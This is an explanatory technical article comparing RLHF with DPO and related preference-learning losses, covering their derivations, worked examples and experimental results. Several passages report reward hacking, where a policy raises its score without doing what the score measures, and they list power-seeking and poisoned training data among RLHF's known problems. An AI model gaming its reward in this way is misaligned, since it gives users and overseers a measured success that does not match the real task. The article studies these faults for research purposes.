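# Whether direct preference optimization and related methods escape the limitations of RLHF

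## Human-feedback training and the problems found in it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. In its classic form, developers first train a second model, the reward model, to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. They then train the language model to give answers that the reward model rates highly, using reinforcement learning, in which a system tries out behaviour and shifts towards whatever earns a high score.

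Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to train on the same judgements with a supervised loss, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Their method (DPO) and its later relatives are known as direct preference methods. They are simpler to run than RLHF, but it is less clear whether they escape its faults, because some of those faults arise in the judgements themselves, before any reward model exists, and others could affect any model that learns from a limited set of comparisons.

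### From demonstrations to comparisons

In pretraining, a language model learns from a large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. The pretrained model can continue a document but does not reliably do what a user asks. The first step in correcting this is supervised fine-tuning, in which people write good answers to a range of prompts and the model is trained to assign those answers a higher probability. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors and used some 13,000 prompts for this step in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Their work produced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, and their pipeline became the standard.

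Good written answers are expensive to produce, and for qualities such as tone or harmlessness there is rarely one correct answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) points out that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. Comparing answers also seems easier than scoring them. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) found that people struggled to give consistent numerical scores, while in synthetic tasks comparisons were almost as useful as scores.

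Liu and colleagues give a comparison from PRISM, a public dataset. A user asked whether the model knew who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, then added that political positions change and that the user should check a recent source. The person judging preferred GPT-4's answer, so it is labeled "chosen" and the other "rejected". The label records only that preference, so it does not show whether the person cared about the correct name, the full sentences or the advice to check.

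Labellers often rank several answers at once. Ouyang and colleagues showed them four to nine answers per prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs, and collected rankings for about 33,000 prompts.

### The Bradley–Terry model and the reward model

To turn such choices into a score, developers need an assumption about how preferences arise. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives every answer *y* to a prompt *x* a hidden score *r(x, y)* and makes the chance of one answer beating another depend only on the difference between their scores:

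$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. If the Ramaphosa answer has a score of 2.0 and the Zuma answer 0.5, the difference is 1.5, and the formula predicts that people will choose the Ramaphosa answer about 82% of the time. Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the prediction, so comparisons can reveal only relative scores.

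The assumption is stronger than it looks. If 82% of choices favour the Ramaphosa answer, the model fits a gap of 1.5 with some noise, whether everyone is slightly inconsistent or 18% of people always prefer the bare name.

The reward model is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. Training adjusts it to make the observed choices as probable as possible, which means minimizing

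$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where *y_w* is the chosen answer and *y_l* the rejected one. With the scores above, the loss on this pair is 0.20. If the reward model had the two scores the wrong way round, the loss would be 1.70, and the correction would be correspondingly larger.

Ouyang and colleagues tested how well reward models predict human preferences by splitting their labellers into five groups, training the models on four and testing them on the fifth. The models predicted the held-out group's preferences 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the groups they were trained on. Labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A reward model therefore predicted a labeller's choice nearly as well as another labeller did, but was still wrong in about three cases out of ten.

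### Training the policy

In the second stage the language model takes the name of policy: a probability distribution over answers to each prompt. Developers want a policy with high expected reward, but they do not maximize reward alone. They subtract a penalty for moving away from a frozen reference model, normally the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

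The second term is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution over answers has moved from the reference model's. To compute it, one samples answers from the policy, takes the logarithm of each answer's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model, and averages the results. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. The setting β (beta) controls the size of the penalty for diverging. If training has made the Ramaphosa answer three times as probable as it was under the reference model, the logarithm is 1.10. With β at 0.1, the penalty subtracts 0.11 from the answer's score of 2.0.

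Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, give two reasons for the penalty. It deters the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output, and it keeps the policy's answers close to those the reward model saw in training, where its scores are meaningful. In their experiments on style, Ziegler and colleagues also relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic, because their labellers judged only style. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents the same objective, warning that a policy trained on the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors. The penalty does not fix those errors, though, and in the experiments of *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) it acted much like stopping the training early.

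The usual algorithm for this stage is proximal policy optimization (PPO). Developers cannot differentiate the objective directly because the policy samples each answer as a string of discrete tokens. Instead, the policy answers a batch of prompts, the reward model scores each finished answer, and the algorithm deducts the KL penalty token by token. Another network, the value function, estimates the expected reward. PPO makes tokens more probable where the result exceeded that estimate and less probable where it fell short. It also limits how far the policy can move in one update, which keeps the policy near its own recent version, while the KL penalty keeps it near the reference model.

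The procedure worked well enough to become standard. Labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, which was over 100 times larger. But the procedure is also cumbersome, because developers must run a reference model, a reward model and a value function besides the policy, and must keep generating new answers throughout training. Rafailov and colleagues said they looked for a simpler method because the training was complex and unstable.

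### The 2023 catalogue of problems

In July 2023, two months after DPO appeared, more than 30 researchers published *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023), a survey of the problems with RLHF. By then, RLHF was part of the training of GPT-4, Claude, Bard and Llama 2-Chat. The survey groups the problems by whether they arise in the human feedback, the reward model or the policy. A short fourth group covers problems that come from training the reward model and the policy together.

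The survey describes 23 problems. It labels ten of them fundamental, meaning that overcoming them would require a method that is no longer a form of RLHF. It labels the other 13 tractable, meaning that better practice within RLHF could deal with them.

| Where the problem arises | Fundamental | Tractable |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People judge difficult work poorly; people can be misled; good data costs more; richer kinds of feedback take more effort | Unrepresentative labellers; harmful biases; deliberate poisoning of the data; careless mistakes; labellers who see only part of the situation; a skewed selection of examples |
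| Reward model | A reward function represents one person's values badly; a single function cannot represent a diverse society; the model can learn the wrong lesson from correct labels; optimizing an imperfect score leads to reward hacking | Reward models are difficult and expensive to evaluate |
| Policy | The policy can fail in deployment even after correct rewards; optimal reinforcement learning agents tend to seek power | Reinforcement learning is hard to get right; adversaries can exploit the policy; the pretrained model passes on its biases; answers lose variety |
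| Reward model and policy together | None | The data shift as both models change; the policy can overfit if fresh labels come too seldom |

Ziegler and colleagues ran into the first group of problems when they used 60,000 human comparisons to train models to summarize articles and online posts. The models became what they called "smart copiers", which copied whole sentences from the source and skipped irrelevant openings. Labellers preferred the results to summaries written by people. Their instructions told them to penalize inaccuracy but didn't mention copying, and some apparently used copying as a quick check that a summary was accurate. A year later, Stiennon and colleagues trained their labellers closely, monitored them throughout and reached 77% agreement between labellers and researchers. This supports calling careless judging "tractable", but gives much less support for applying that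 label to work that people cannot judge even with care. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which evaluators with unlimited time missed more than half of the critical errors in a model's summaries.

The typical failure of the reward model is reward hacking, in which the policy raises its score without doing what the score was meant to measure. In a controlled experiment, Ziegler and colleagues trained a classifier on Amazon reviews to detect positive text, then rewarded a policy for continuing book passages in ways the classifier rated as positive. The further they let the policy move from its starting point, the higher the reward rose and the less natural the text became. Because the reward was known exactly, the experiment isolates one cause, which is that the score left out sensible prose, something readers want. A reward model trained on human comparisons can have the same gap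 and can also be wrong about the preferences it does cover. According to Casper and colleagues, language models trained without the KL penalty often end up producing nonsense.

The third group contains problems that can make the policy turn out badly even when the reward is perfectly accurate. For example, GPT-4 was less well calibrated on question-answering after RLHF, meaning that its probabilities were a less accurate guide to how often it was right. The survey connects this with a general loss of variety. Pretraining favours giving each answer as often as it occurs in the data, but reinforcement learning favours giving the highest-scoring answer nearly every time. The survey considers this problem tractable. It calls two other policy problems fundamental, but its evidence for them in language models is weaker and consists largely of scenarios, such as a chatbot with an incentive to steer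 people away from difficult subjects.

### What the catalogue implies for DPO

Casper and colleagues call a problem with RLHF "fundamental" only if some other method is needed to overcome it. They don't count methods that train without a reward model as RLHF, so DPO qualifies as another method. The word "fundamental" might therefore seem to favour DPO.

The survey's reasons for its labels, however, suggest that DPO inherits most of the fundamental problems. All four fundamental problems with feedback stem from the limits of human judgement or the cost of collecting it, and DPO learns from the same judgements. Two more, one about the reward model and one about the policy, arise because no finite sample can represent an unlimited range of situations. The survey describes the difficulty of representing a diverse society as a limitation of AI alignment itself. The difficulty of capturing one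 person's values in a reward function also carries over, as long as the new method keeps the Bradley–Terry model. Only the remaining two, reward hacking and power-seeking, have explanations tied to reinforcement learning or to agents that pursue rewards. The survey already classifies the problem DPO most obviously avoids, the instability of reinforcement learning, as tractable. It also describes the distinction between the two labels as imprecise and calls several cases marginal.

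The survey barely discusses DPO. It cites the DPO paper once, in a passage on supervised alternatives to reinforcement learning, among methods that "utilize feedback provided by the reward model". That description does not apply to DPO, which fits the policy to the comparisons without a separate reward model. The survey also does not check DPO against the 23 problems. Liu and colleagues, writing three years later, provide a more useful starting point by treating DPO as a one-stage way of learning from the same noisy preferences that classic RLHF handles in two stages.

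Each problem therefore has to be judged separately, and there are four possible outcomes. A direct preference method may remove the problem, if it drops the part of the process that caused it and nothing else brings it back. PPO's instability is the most likely candidate. The method may instead move the problem. DPO still fits Bradley–Terry scores to comparisons, but inside the policy, so the errors of a reward model could reappear as errors of the policy. The method may also leave the problem unchanged. A labeller who overlooks a false claim produces the same bad label whichever loss is used afterwards. Finally, the method may add a problem that classic RLHF did not have. One candidate is a fall in the probability of the chosen answers during training. Distinguishing a removed problem from one that has moved requires measurements on trained models, because a policy can learn preferences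 badly with or without a separate reward model.

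## How DPO trains without a separate reward model

DPO keeps the KL-penalized objective of classic RLHF. An exact formula gives the best policy under that objective for any reward. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the formula to give the reward for which a particular policy is best. Training can then adjust the policy until the reward it implies fits the choices people made.

### From the objective to the loss

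Take one prompt *x* and any reward *r*. The KL divergence is an average of log-ratios over the policy's own answers, so the whole objective is a single average:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\Big[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\Big]$$

Dividing by −β turns the maximum into a minimum. Since *r*/β is the logarithm of e^(*r*/β), the two terms then merge into one:

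$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\Big[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\Big]$$

The denominator multiplies each answer's probability under the reference model by a factor that grows with its reward. These products do not add up to 1, so they are not yet probabilities. Dividing them by their sum, the partition function *Z(x)*, makes them so:

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

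The quantity to minimize is now KL(π ‖ π\*) − log *Z(x)*. The second term does not depend on the policy. The first is never negative and is zero only when π and π\* are the same, so the best policy is π\*.

In this formula, a smaller β makes the optimal policy favour higher-scoring answers more strongly. In the earlier example, the Ramaphosa answer scored 2.0 and the Zuma answer 0.5. With β at 1, the optimum multiplies the odds in favour of the Ramaphosa answer by e^1.5, or about 4.5. If the two answers were equally likely under the reference model, the policy would choose between them in the same proportions as people do, 82 to 18. With β at 0.1, the factor is e^15, or about 3.3 million, and the policy almost never gives the Zuma answer. DPO has the same optimum, so switching to it from classic RLHF at the same β does not in itself preserve variety.

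Nobody can compute π\* directly for a language model, because *Z(x)* is a sum over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10^470 answers of exactly 100 tokens. Classic RLHF avoids the sum by sampling answers and improving the policy gradually. DPO avoids it by solving for the reward instead. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^{*}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

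The sum is still there, but it now sits in a term that depends only on the prompt and is the same for every answer. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two answers' scores, so the term cancels:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\Big(\beta \log \frac{\pi^{*}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^{*}(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\Big)$$

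Everything on the right is a probability that a language model assigns to a known answer, which is cheap to compute. The last step puts the trainable policy π_θ in the place of the unknown optimum and makes the observed choices as probable as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta \log \frac{\pi_{\theta}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\theta}(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\Big)\Big]$$

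DPO uses the loss that trains the reward model in classic RLHF, but replaces the reward model's score with a log-ratio. Rafailov and colleagues derive a similar loss for rankings of several answers, using the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry from pairs to longer lists.

### One training step

The scaled log-ratio, β log(π_θ/π_ref), is the answer's implicit reward. It is positive if training has made the answer more probable than under the reference model, and negative if less probable. Suppose β is 0.1 and a pair has these log-probabilities partway through training.

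| Answer | Policy | Reference model | Log-ratio | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | −40 | −42 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Rejected | −50 | −49 | −1 | −0.1 |

The margin between the implicit rewards is 0.3. The modelled chance that a person prefers the chosen answer is σ(0.3), or 0.574, and the loss is −log 0.574, or 0.554. When training began, the policy and the reference model were identical, so the margin was zero and the loss was 0.693.

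The gradient of the loss determines what happens next. Writing r̂ for the implicit reward, it is

$$\nabla_{\theta} \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_l) - \hat r(x,y_w)\big)\,\big(\nabla_{\theta} \log \pi_{\theta}(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_{\theta} \log \pi_{\theta}(y_l \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Training moves against the gradient, so the difference in the last bracket raises the chosen answer's log-probability and lowers the rejected one's. The factor in front of it weights each pair, and here it is σ(−0.3), or 0.426. Every pair starts with a weight of 0.5. The weight approaches 1 if the implicit reward ranks the pair badly wrong and approaches 0 if it ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin. Nathan Lambert labels the weight "how wrong" in *Lecture 6* of his course on RLHF. The main text of the DPO paper gives the weight that follows from the loss, but the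 appendix prints it with the signs reversed, which would give the most weight to pairs the policy already ranks well.

Suppose the step raises the chosen answer's log-probability to −39.5 and lowers the rejected one's to −51. The margin grows to 0.45, the loss falls to 0.493, and the pair's next weight is 0.389. At this β the weight shrinks slowly, dropping below 0.05 only when the margin reaches about 3, which requires the two log-ratios to be about 30 apart.

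The fading weight matters because a log-probability has no lower limit, so training could otherwise keep pushing a rejected answer's probability down forever. Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with "unlikelihood" training, which raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one without this weight. One summary produced by the unlikelihood-trained model was almost entirely the word "when" repeated.

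However, the weight and the loss depend only on the margin. If the two log-probabilities in the example were −43 and −53, the weight and the loss would be the same as before, even though the chosen answer would be less probable than when training began.

### What DPO removes

| Part of training | Classic RLHF with PPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Human comparisons | Needed | Needed |
| Policy | Trained | Trained |
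| Reference model | Runs during training | Runs during training, or once beforehand |
| Reward model | A separate network | None |
| Value function | A further network | None |
| New answers | The policy generates them throughout | None |
| KL penalty | Deducted on answers the policy generates | Enters through the log-ratios of answers in the dataset |

Neither the reference model nor the dataset changes during training, so developers can compute and store the reference model's log-probabilities beforehand. They can then leave the model out of memory during training, which Lambert says cuts peak memory by about half. DPO also needs no value function, but this is less distinctive. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) lists several newer reinforcement learning methods, such as GRPO, that also do without one, though they still need the policy to generate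 answers.

The derivation also helps explain why PPO can be unstable. Some prompts lead to high scores whatever the answer, and others to low ones. The term β log *Z(x)* measures this general level. Omitting the term from PPO's objective doesn't change the best policy, but the gradient becomes noisy because a high score may reflect an easy prompt rather than a good answer. PPO can estimate the level with its value function, but errors in that estimate are a source of instability. DPO compares two answers to the same prompt, so the level cancels exactly.

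DPO removes the tuning that PPO requires but still needs some of its own. Rafailov and colleagues used a β of 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarization, with a learning rate of one millionth, and reported doing almost no tuning. Lambert recalls that others didn't find data and settings that made DPO work until about the autumn of 2023.

As designed, DPO has the reference model generate both answers in each pair, and people then compare them. In practice, developers often reuse public comparisons of answers that another model generated. When that model is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune their own starting model on the chosen answers and use the result as the reference model, which reduces the mismatch between the reference model and the data.

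### The reward inside the policy

DPO needs no separate reward network because the policy itself defines an implicit reward. Substituting the implicit reward of any policy π for *r* in the formula for the optimal policy turns e^(*r*/β) into π/π_ref. The reference probabilities then cancel, and *Z(x)* becomes the sum of the policy's own probabilities, which is 1, so the formula returns π. Every policy is therefore optimal for its own implicit reward, and once DPO has fitted that reward to the comparisons, no reinforcement learning is needed.

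In theory, this form doesn't restrict which preferences DPO can learn. Adding the same amount to every score for a prompt changes neither the predicted choices nor the best policy, so rewards that differ only in this way are interchangeable. Rafailov and colleagues prove that each set of interchangeable rewards contains exactly one that is a scaled log-ratio, provided the reference model gives every answer a probability above zero.

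If labellers tend to choose longer answers regardless of quality, a reward model can learn to give longer answers higher scores, and a DPO policy can learn to favour them too. In classic RLHF, developers can test the reward model on held-out comparisons before any policy learns from it. They can test DPO's implicit reward the same way, but by then the policy has already changed.

A good result on that test is also weak evidence about the answers the policy will give. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) used the DPO loss to train a one-billion-parameter model on pairs of routes through a graph. The chosen route was always a Hamiltonian cycle, which visits every point once and returns to the start, and the rejected route never was. The implicit reward ranked 99.3% of new pairs correctly, compared with 98.0% for a separate reward model,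 but the policy never produced a correct cycle. The implicit reward depends on the ratio between a route's probability under the policy and its probability under the reference model, so training can make a correct route a hundred times more probable while leaving it too improbable to appear in practice.

### The conditions for equivalence

The derivation shows that classic RLHF and DPO have the same optimum, but only under certain conditions. One condition is that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, because the prompt-specific term cancels only if choices depend on a difference in scores. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, consider this assumption unreasonable when comparisons are pooled from many raters, as they are in large datasets. Classic RLHF usually makes the same assumption, so both methods are affected when it fails.

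The policy must also be able to represent the optimum. The derivation minimizes over all possible distributions, as if training could set the probability of each answer independently, but in a real network, changing one answer's probability changes those of others. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) prove in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* that RLHF and DPO perform equally well if the reward model can represent the true reward, the policy can represent the optimal policy, and training has unlimited data and finds the exact optimum. If the reward model or the policy can't do so, either method can outperform the other.

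The third condition is coverage, meaning that the data must include comparisons of the kinds of answer the trained model might give. The DPO loss includes only answers that appear in the comparisons, so it does not directly constrain the probability of any other answer. In PPO, if one of those other answers became likely, it would appear in the policy's samples and the KL penalty would count against it. The analysis by Shi and colleagues satisfies the coverage condition by assuming unlimited comparisons of answers drawn from the reference model.

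Swamy and colleagues, however, prove an equivalence that holds however few comparisons there are. They assume that the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of rewards, that the policy can reach the optimum, and that training finds it. The two results are compatible. With little data, many different rewards fit the comparisons equally well, and each has its own best policy. Classic RLHF and DPO then have the same set of optima, but two training runs won't necessarily reach the same one, or one that people would like.

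DPO can also need more data than a method with a separate reward model, even when both could in principle reach the same policy. Shi and colleagues show this with an artificial task in which only *k* of *d* features affect the reward. With *n* comparisons, the error of DPO's estimate is at least on the order of *d/n*. A reward model that exploits the sparsity reduces the error to roughly (*k* log *d*)/*n*, which is much smaller when few features matter.

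Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that the equivalence also requires the optimal policy to give the chosen answer a higher probability than the rejected one. This condition can fail because the optimal policy's log-probability difference between the chosen and rejected answers is the reference model's difference plus the reward gap divided by β. Suppose the reference model puts the chosen answer's log-probability 20 below the rejected one's, which can easily happen if the chosen answer is much longer. A reward gap of 1.5 with β at 0.1 adds 15, so the optimal policy still puts the chosen answer 5 below, and the rejected answer is about 148 times as probable.

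Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO and RLHF pursue different objectives in such cases. But their formula applies to the optimum of classic RLHF, and they acknowledge that RLHF also ends up favouring the rejected answer. The derivation of DPO doesn't require the optimal policy to favour the chosen answer. The example is better read as showing a limit of both methods, which move the reference model towards people's preferences but may not move it far enough if it starts too far from them.

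### The experiments of 2023

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks, using models of up to 6 billion parameters. In the first, they trained GPT-2-large to continue the opening words of film reviews with positive text. A sentiment classifier, rather than human judges, labelled the training pairs, six for each of 25,000 openings. The classifier also served as the true reward, so the researchers could measure exactly how much reward each policy gained for a given KL divergence. In 22 training runs across several methods and settings, DPO achieved the highest reward at every level of divergence, beating even versions of PPO trained directly on the classifier's scores.

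DPO and PPO have the same objective here, so they would have tied if both had optimized it perfectly. The gap shows how far PPO fell short of the optimum in these implementations. This supports the claim that DPO is easier to optimize, but it isn't evidence about human preferences, because no humans took part.

The second task used Reddit posts and the human comparisons of summaries that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. GPT-4 judged each model's summary against one written by a person. Both methods started from the same fine-tuned GPT-J model. At a sampling temperature of zero, where the model always picks the most probable next token, DPO won about 61% of the time and PPO 57%. At higher temperatures, PPO's results fell much faster than DPO's. Further fine-tuning on the chosen summaries alone brought little improvement, so the benefit came from the contrast with the rejected ones.

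The researchers also asked 25 volunteers, mostly Stanford students, to compare the summaries directly. In 272 judgements, the volunteers preferred DPO's summary to PPO's 58% of the time. Two volunteers judging the same pair agreed in only 65% of cases. GPT-4's choices depended on the prompt. It chose DPO's summary 47% of the time when asked which summary better covered the important points, and 54% when the prompt also asked for concision. The researchers used the second prompt for their main results because its results were closer to the human judgements. The results show that DPO was at least competitive with PPO on this task, but its lead is small given a sampling error of about three points in the human figure and a seven-point difference between two reasonable prompts.

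For the third task, dialogue, the researchers trained the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on Anthropic's public dataset of 170,000 conversations with an assistant. GPT-4 compared the model's answers with the preferred answers in the test set. DPO was the only computationally efficient method that improved on those answers. It matched or beat a method that needs much more computation because it generates 128 answers and keeps the one a reward model scores highest.

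The researchers did not directly compare DPO with a well-trained PPO model on this task. They tried a publicly available PPO model but could not get it to outperform the untrained Pythia model, so they used the best-of-128 method as a rough substitute. GPT-4 also made mistakes as a judge. When comparing answers to "what is 7 plus 2", it rated the dataset's answer, 11, above a rambling DPO answer that gave 9.

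### Questions the first experiments left open

Rafailov and colleagues asked how well DPO would generalize to new kinds of input compared with learning from an explicit reward. They tested this only by having policies trained on Reddit posts summarize news articles. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the human-written ones 36% of the time, compared with 26% for PPO's. The researchers called this initial evidence and asked for a more comprehensive study.

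*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) found that the implicit reward fits the training data about as well as an explicit reward model but is less accurate on new data, especially when the new data differ in kind from the training data. To find the cause, Razin and colleagues then trained both types of reward model from the same six language models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using the same data and the same loss. The implicit reward models were generally less accurate than the explicit ones when the test answers were paraphrased or translated, but did as well or better on mathematics and code, which were new subjects for both.

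Their explanation is that an explicit reward model scores a network's internal representation of the whole answer, which is similar for two answers that mean the same thing. An implicit reward adds up the log-ratios of particular tokens, so raising it for one wording may leave it unchanged, or even lower it, for another wording of the same answer. Moving the reward into the policy therefore makes the reward worse at ranking answers. Neither finding directly contradicts the result on news articles, which concerned the quality of the answers the policies wrote.

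Rafailov and colleagues also left open whether DPO would work on models orders of magnitude larger, and whether a DPO policy could improve by labelling its own answers to new prompts. Developers have since used DPO in released models including Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, according to Lambert. In the dialogue experiment, DPO's win rate dipped slightly late in training, and the researchers asked whether this was over-optimization, the DPO counterpart of a policy exploiting a reward model's errors. A single dip could not settle the question, but it was an early sign that removing the separate reward model might not prevent over-optimization.

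## Choosing a loss among DPO, IPO, KTO and later variants

DPO takes its logistic curve from the Bradley–Terry model, but little else in the method depends on that curve. Researchers have since tried other curves, other kinds of labels, and losses with no reference model, mostly to correct a specific weakness of DPO or classic RLHF.

### One form for three losses

*Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) puts several of these methods into a common form. If ρ is the chosen answer's log-ratio minus the rejected one's, the margin between their implicit rewards is βρ. Each method minimizes the average of *f*(βρ) over the dataset, where *f* is a convex function, meaning that its slope never decreases as the margin grows. DPO uses a logistic loss, SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration) a hinge loss, and IPO (identity preference optimization) a squared loss.

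| Method | *f*(βρ) | Slope at margin 0 | At 0.3 | At 1.5 | At 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | log(1 + e^(−βρ)) | −0.50 | −0.43 | −0.18 | −0.05 |
| SLiC | max(0, 1 − βρ) | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| IPO | (βρ − 1)² | −2 | −1.4 | +1 | +4 |

Training widens the margin where the slope is negative and narrows it where the slope is positive. The pair in the earlier worked example had a margin of 0.3, so all three losses would widen it. Once the margin exceeds 1, DPO keeps widening it with less and less force, SLiC stops changing it, and IPO narrows it.

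Tang and colleagues derive this form by treating preference learning as classification, where the task is to predict which of two answers a person chose. The natural loss would be the number of wrong predictions, but that number changes in jumps, so it has no slope for training to follow. Statisticians therefore replace it with a convex curve, and almost any convex curve will do if it slopes downward at zero.

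Changing *f* preserves the link to classic RLHF. Tang and colleagues prove that the policy minimizing any of these losses is the best policy for a reward model trained with the same *f*. Choosing a direct preference loss therefore also means choosing how to fit the policy's implicit reward. The original SLiC differs a little from these losses because it applies the hinge to the policy's own probabilities, without a reference model, and adds an ordinary language-modelling loss.

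### When one answer always wins

The difference between the curves matters most when the labels all agree. Suppose everyone prefers answer A to answer B. The Bradley–Terry model can predict a 100% preference only if A's reward exceeds B's by an infinite amount. The best policy depends on this gap divided by β, which is still infinite. As Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) point out in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, DPO's optimum then gives B a probability of zero, whatever β is.

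Small samples of preferences are often unanimous, even though people rarely all agree. If 80% of people prefer A, three judgements will all favour A about half the time, and a single judgement always produces a 100% win rate for one answer or the other. The KL penalty is therefore weakest for the comparisons with the fewest judgements.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trace the problem to what the training objective rewards. They write a general objective that maximizes some function Ψ of *p*, the probability that an answer wins, minus the usual KL penalty. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, classic RLHF and DPO both correspond to choosing the log-odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), for Ψ. Log-odds stretch the ends of the scale, so going from a 99% to a 99.9% win rate counts as much as going from 50% to 91%. IPO (identity preference optimization) uses the identity function for Ψ, so it maximizes the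 win rate itself. A win rate cannot exceed 1, so the KL penalty is always weighed against a finite value.

The resulting loss is a simple regression:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\rho - \frac{1}{2\tau}\Big)^2\Big]$$

Here τ serves the same purpose as β. The target comes from counting each judgement in both directions. The target gap is 1/τ when the judgement is read as "chosen beats rejected" and 0 when it is read as "rejected does not beat chosen", so the average is 1/(2τ). At τ = 0.1 the target is 5, which means the ratio of the chosen answer's probability to the rejected one's is about 148 times what it was under the reference model.

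When two answers are compared only with each other, the share of people who prefer the better one determines the gap at which each loss settles. With β and τ both set to 0.1, the gaps are as follows.

| Share preferring the better answer | DPO's gap | IPO's gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 13.9 | 3.0 |
| 99% | 46.0 | 4.9 |
| 99.9% | 69.1 | 4.99 |
| 100% | No limit | 5 |

Classic RLHF fits the same Bradley–Terry model, so in theory it has the same fault. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that it suffers less in practice because the reward model fits the labels imperfectly. Developers regularize reward models, which keeps the scores finite. Suppose an answer that always wins scores only 3 points higher than its rival. The best policy then multiplies the odds of that answer by about 20 when β is 1, but by only 2.7 when β is 3, so the penalty still limits how far the policy moves.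 DPO has no separate reward model to underfit, and fitting the labels perfectly means moving the policy without limit. The explanation is plausible, but their experiments did not include classic RLHF. They also note that stopping DPO early can give some of the same protection.

Their experiments were very small. One had three possible answers and three comparisons, and the best answer won both of its comparisons. After 18,000 training steps, DPO had put nearly all the probability on that answer at every setting of τ, while IPO stayed near the uniform reference policy when τ was large. Each answer's probability was a free parameter. In a language model, answers share parameters, so fitting one pair can worsen the fit to another, which may keep the margins from growing as much. Tang and colleagues expect DPO to behave reasonably well on real preferences, which are almost never unanimous.

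Anyone copying an IPO setting from a paper should check how that paper scales the target. Tang and colleagues write the loss as (βρ − 1)², so the target gap is 1/β, or 10 when β is 0.1. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) uses (βρ − ½)², which keeps the original target of 5 at that β but multiplies the whole loss by β², changing the size of each training step.

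### How much the curve matters in practice

Tang and colleagues compared six losses, including these three, on a summarization task, using an 11-billion-parameter preference model to evaluate the outputs. For each loss they tried a range of β values, trained for 20,000 steps and tested the policy every 2,000 steps. Under every loss, quality rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. The peaks were about equally high and came at about the same KL divergence, but the β that produced them was around 1 for the squared loss and around 10 for most of the others.

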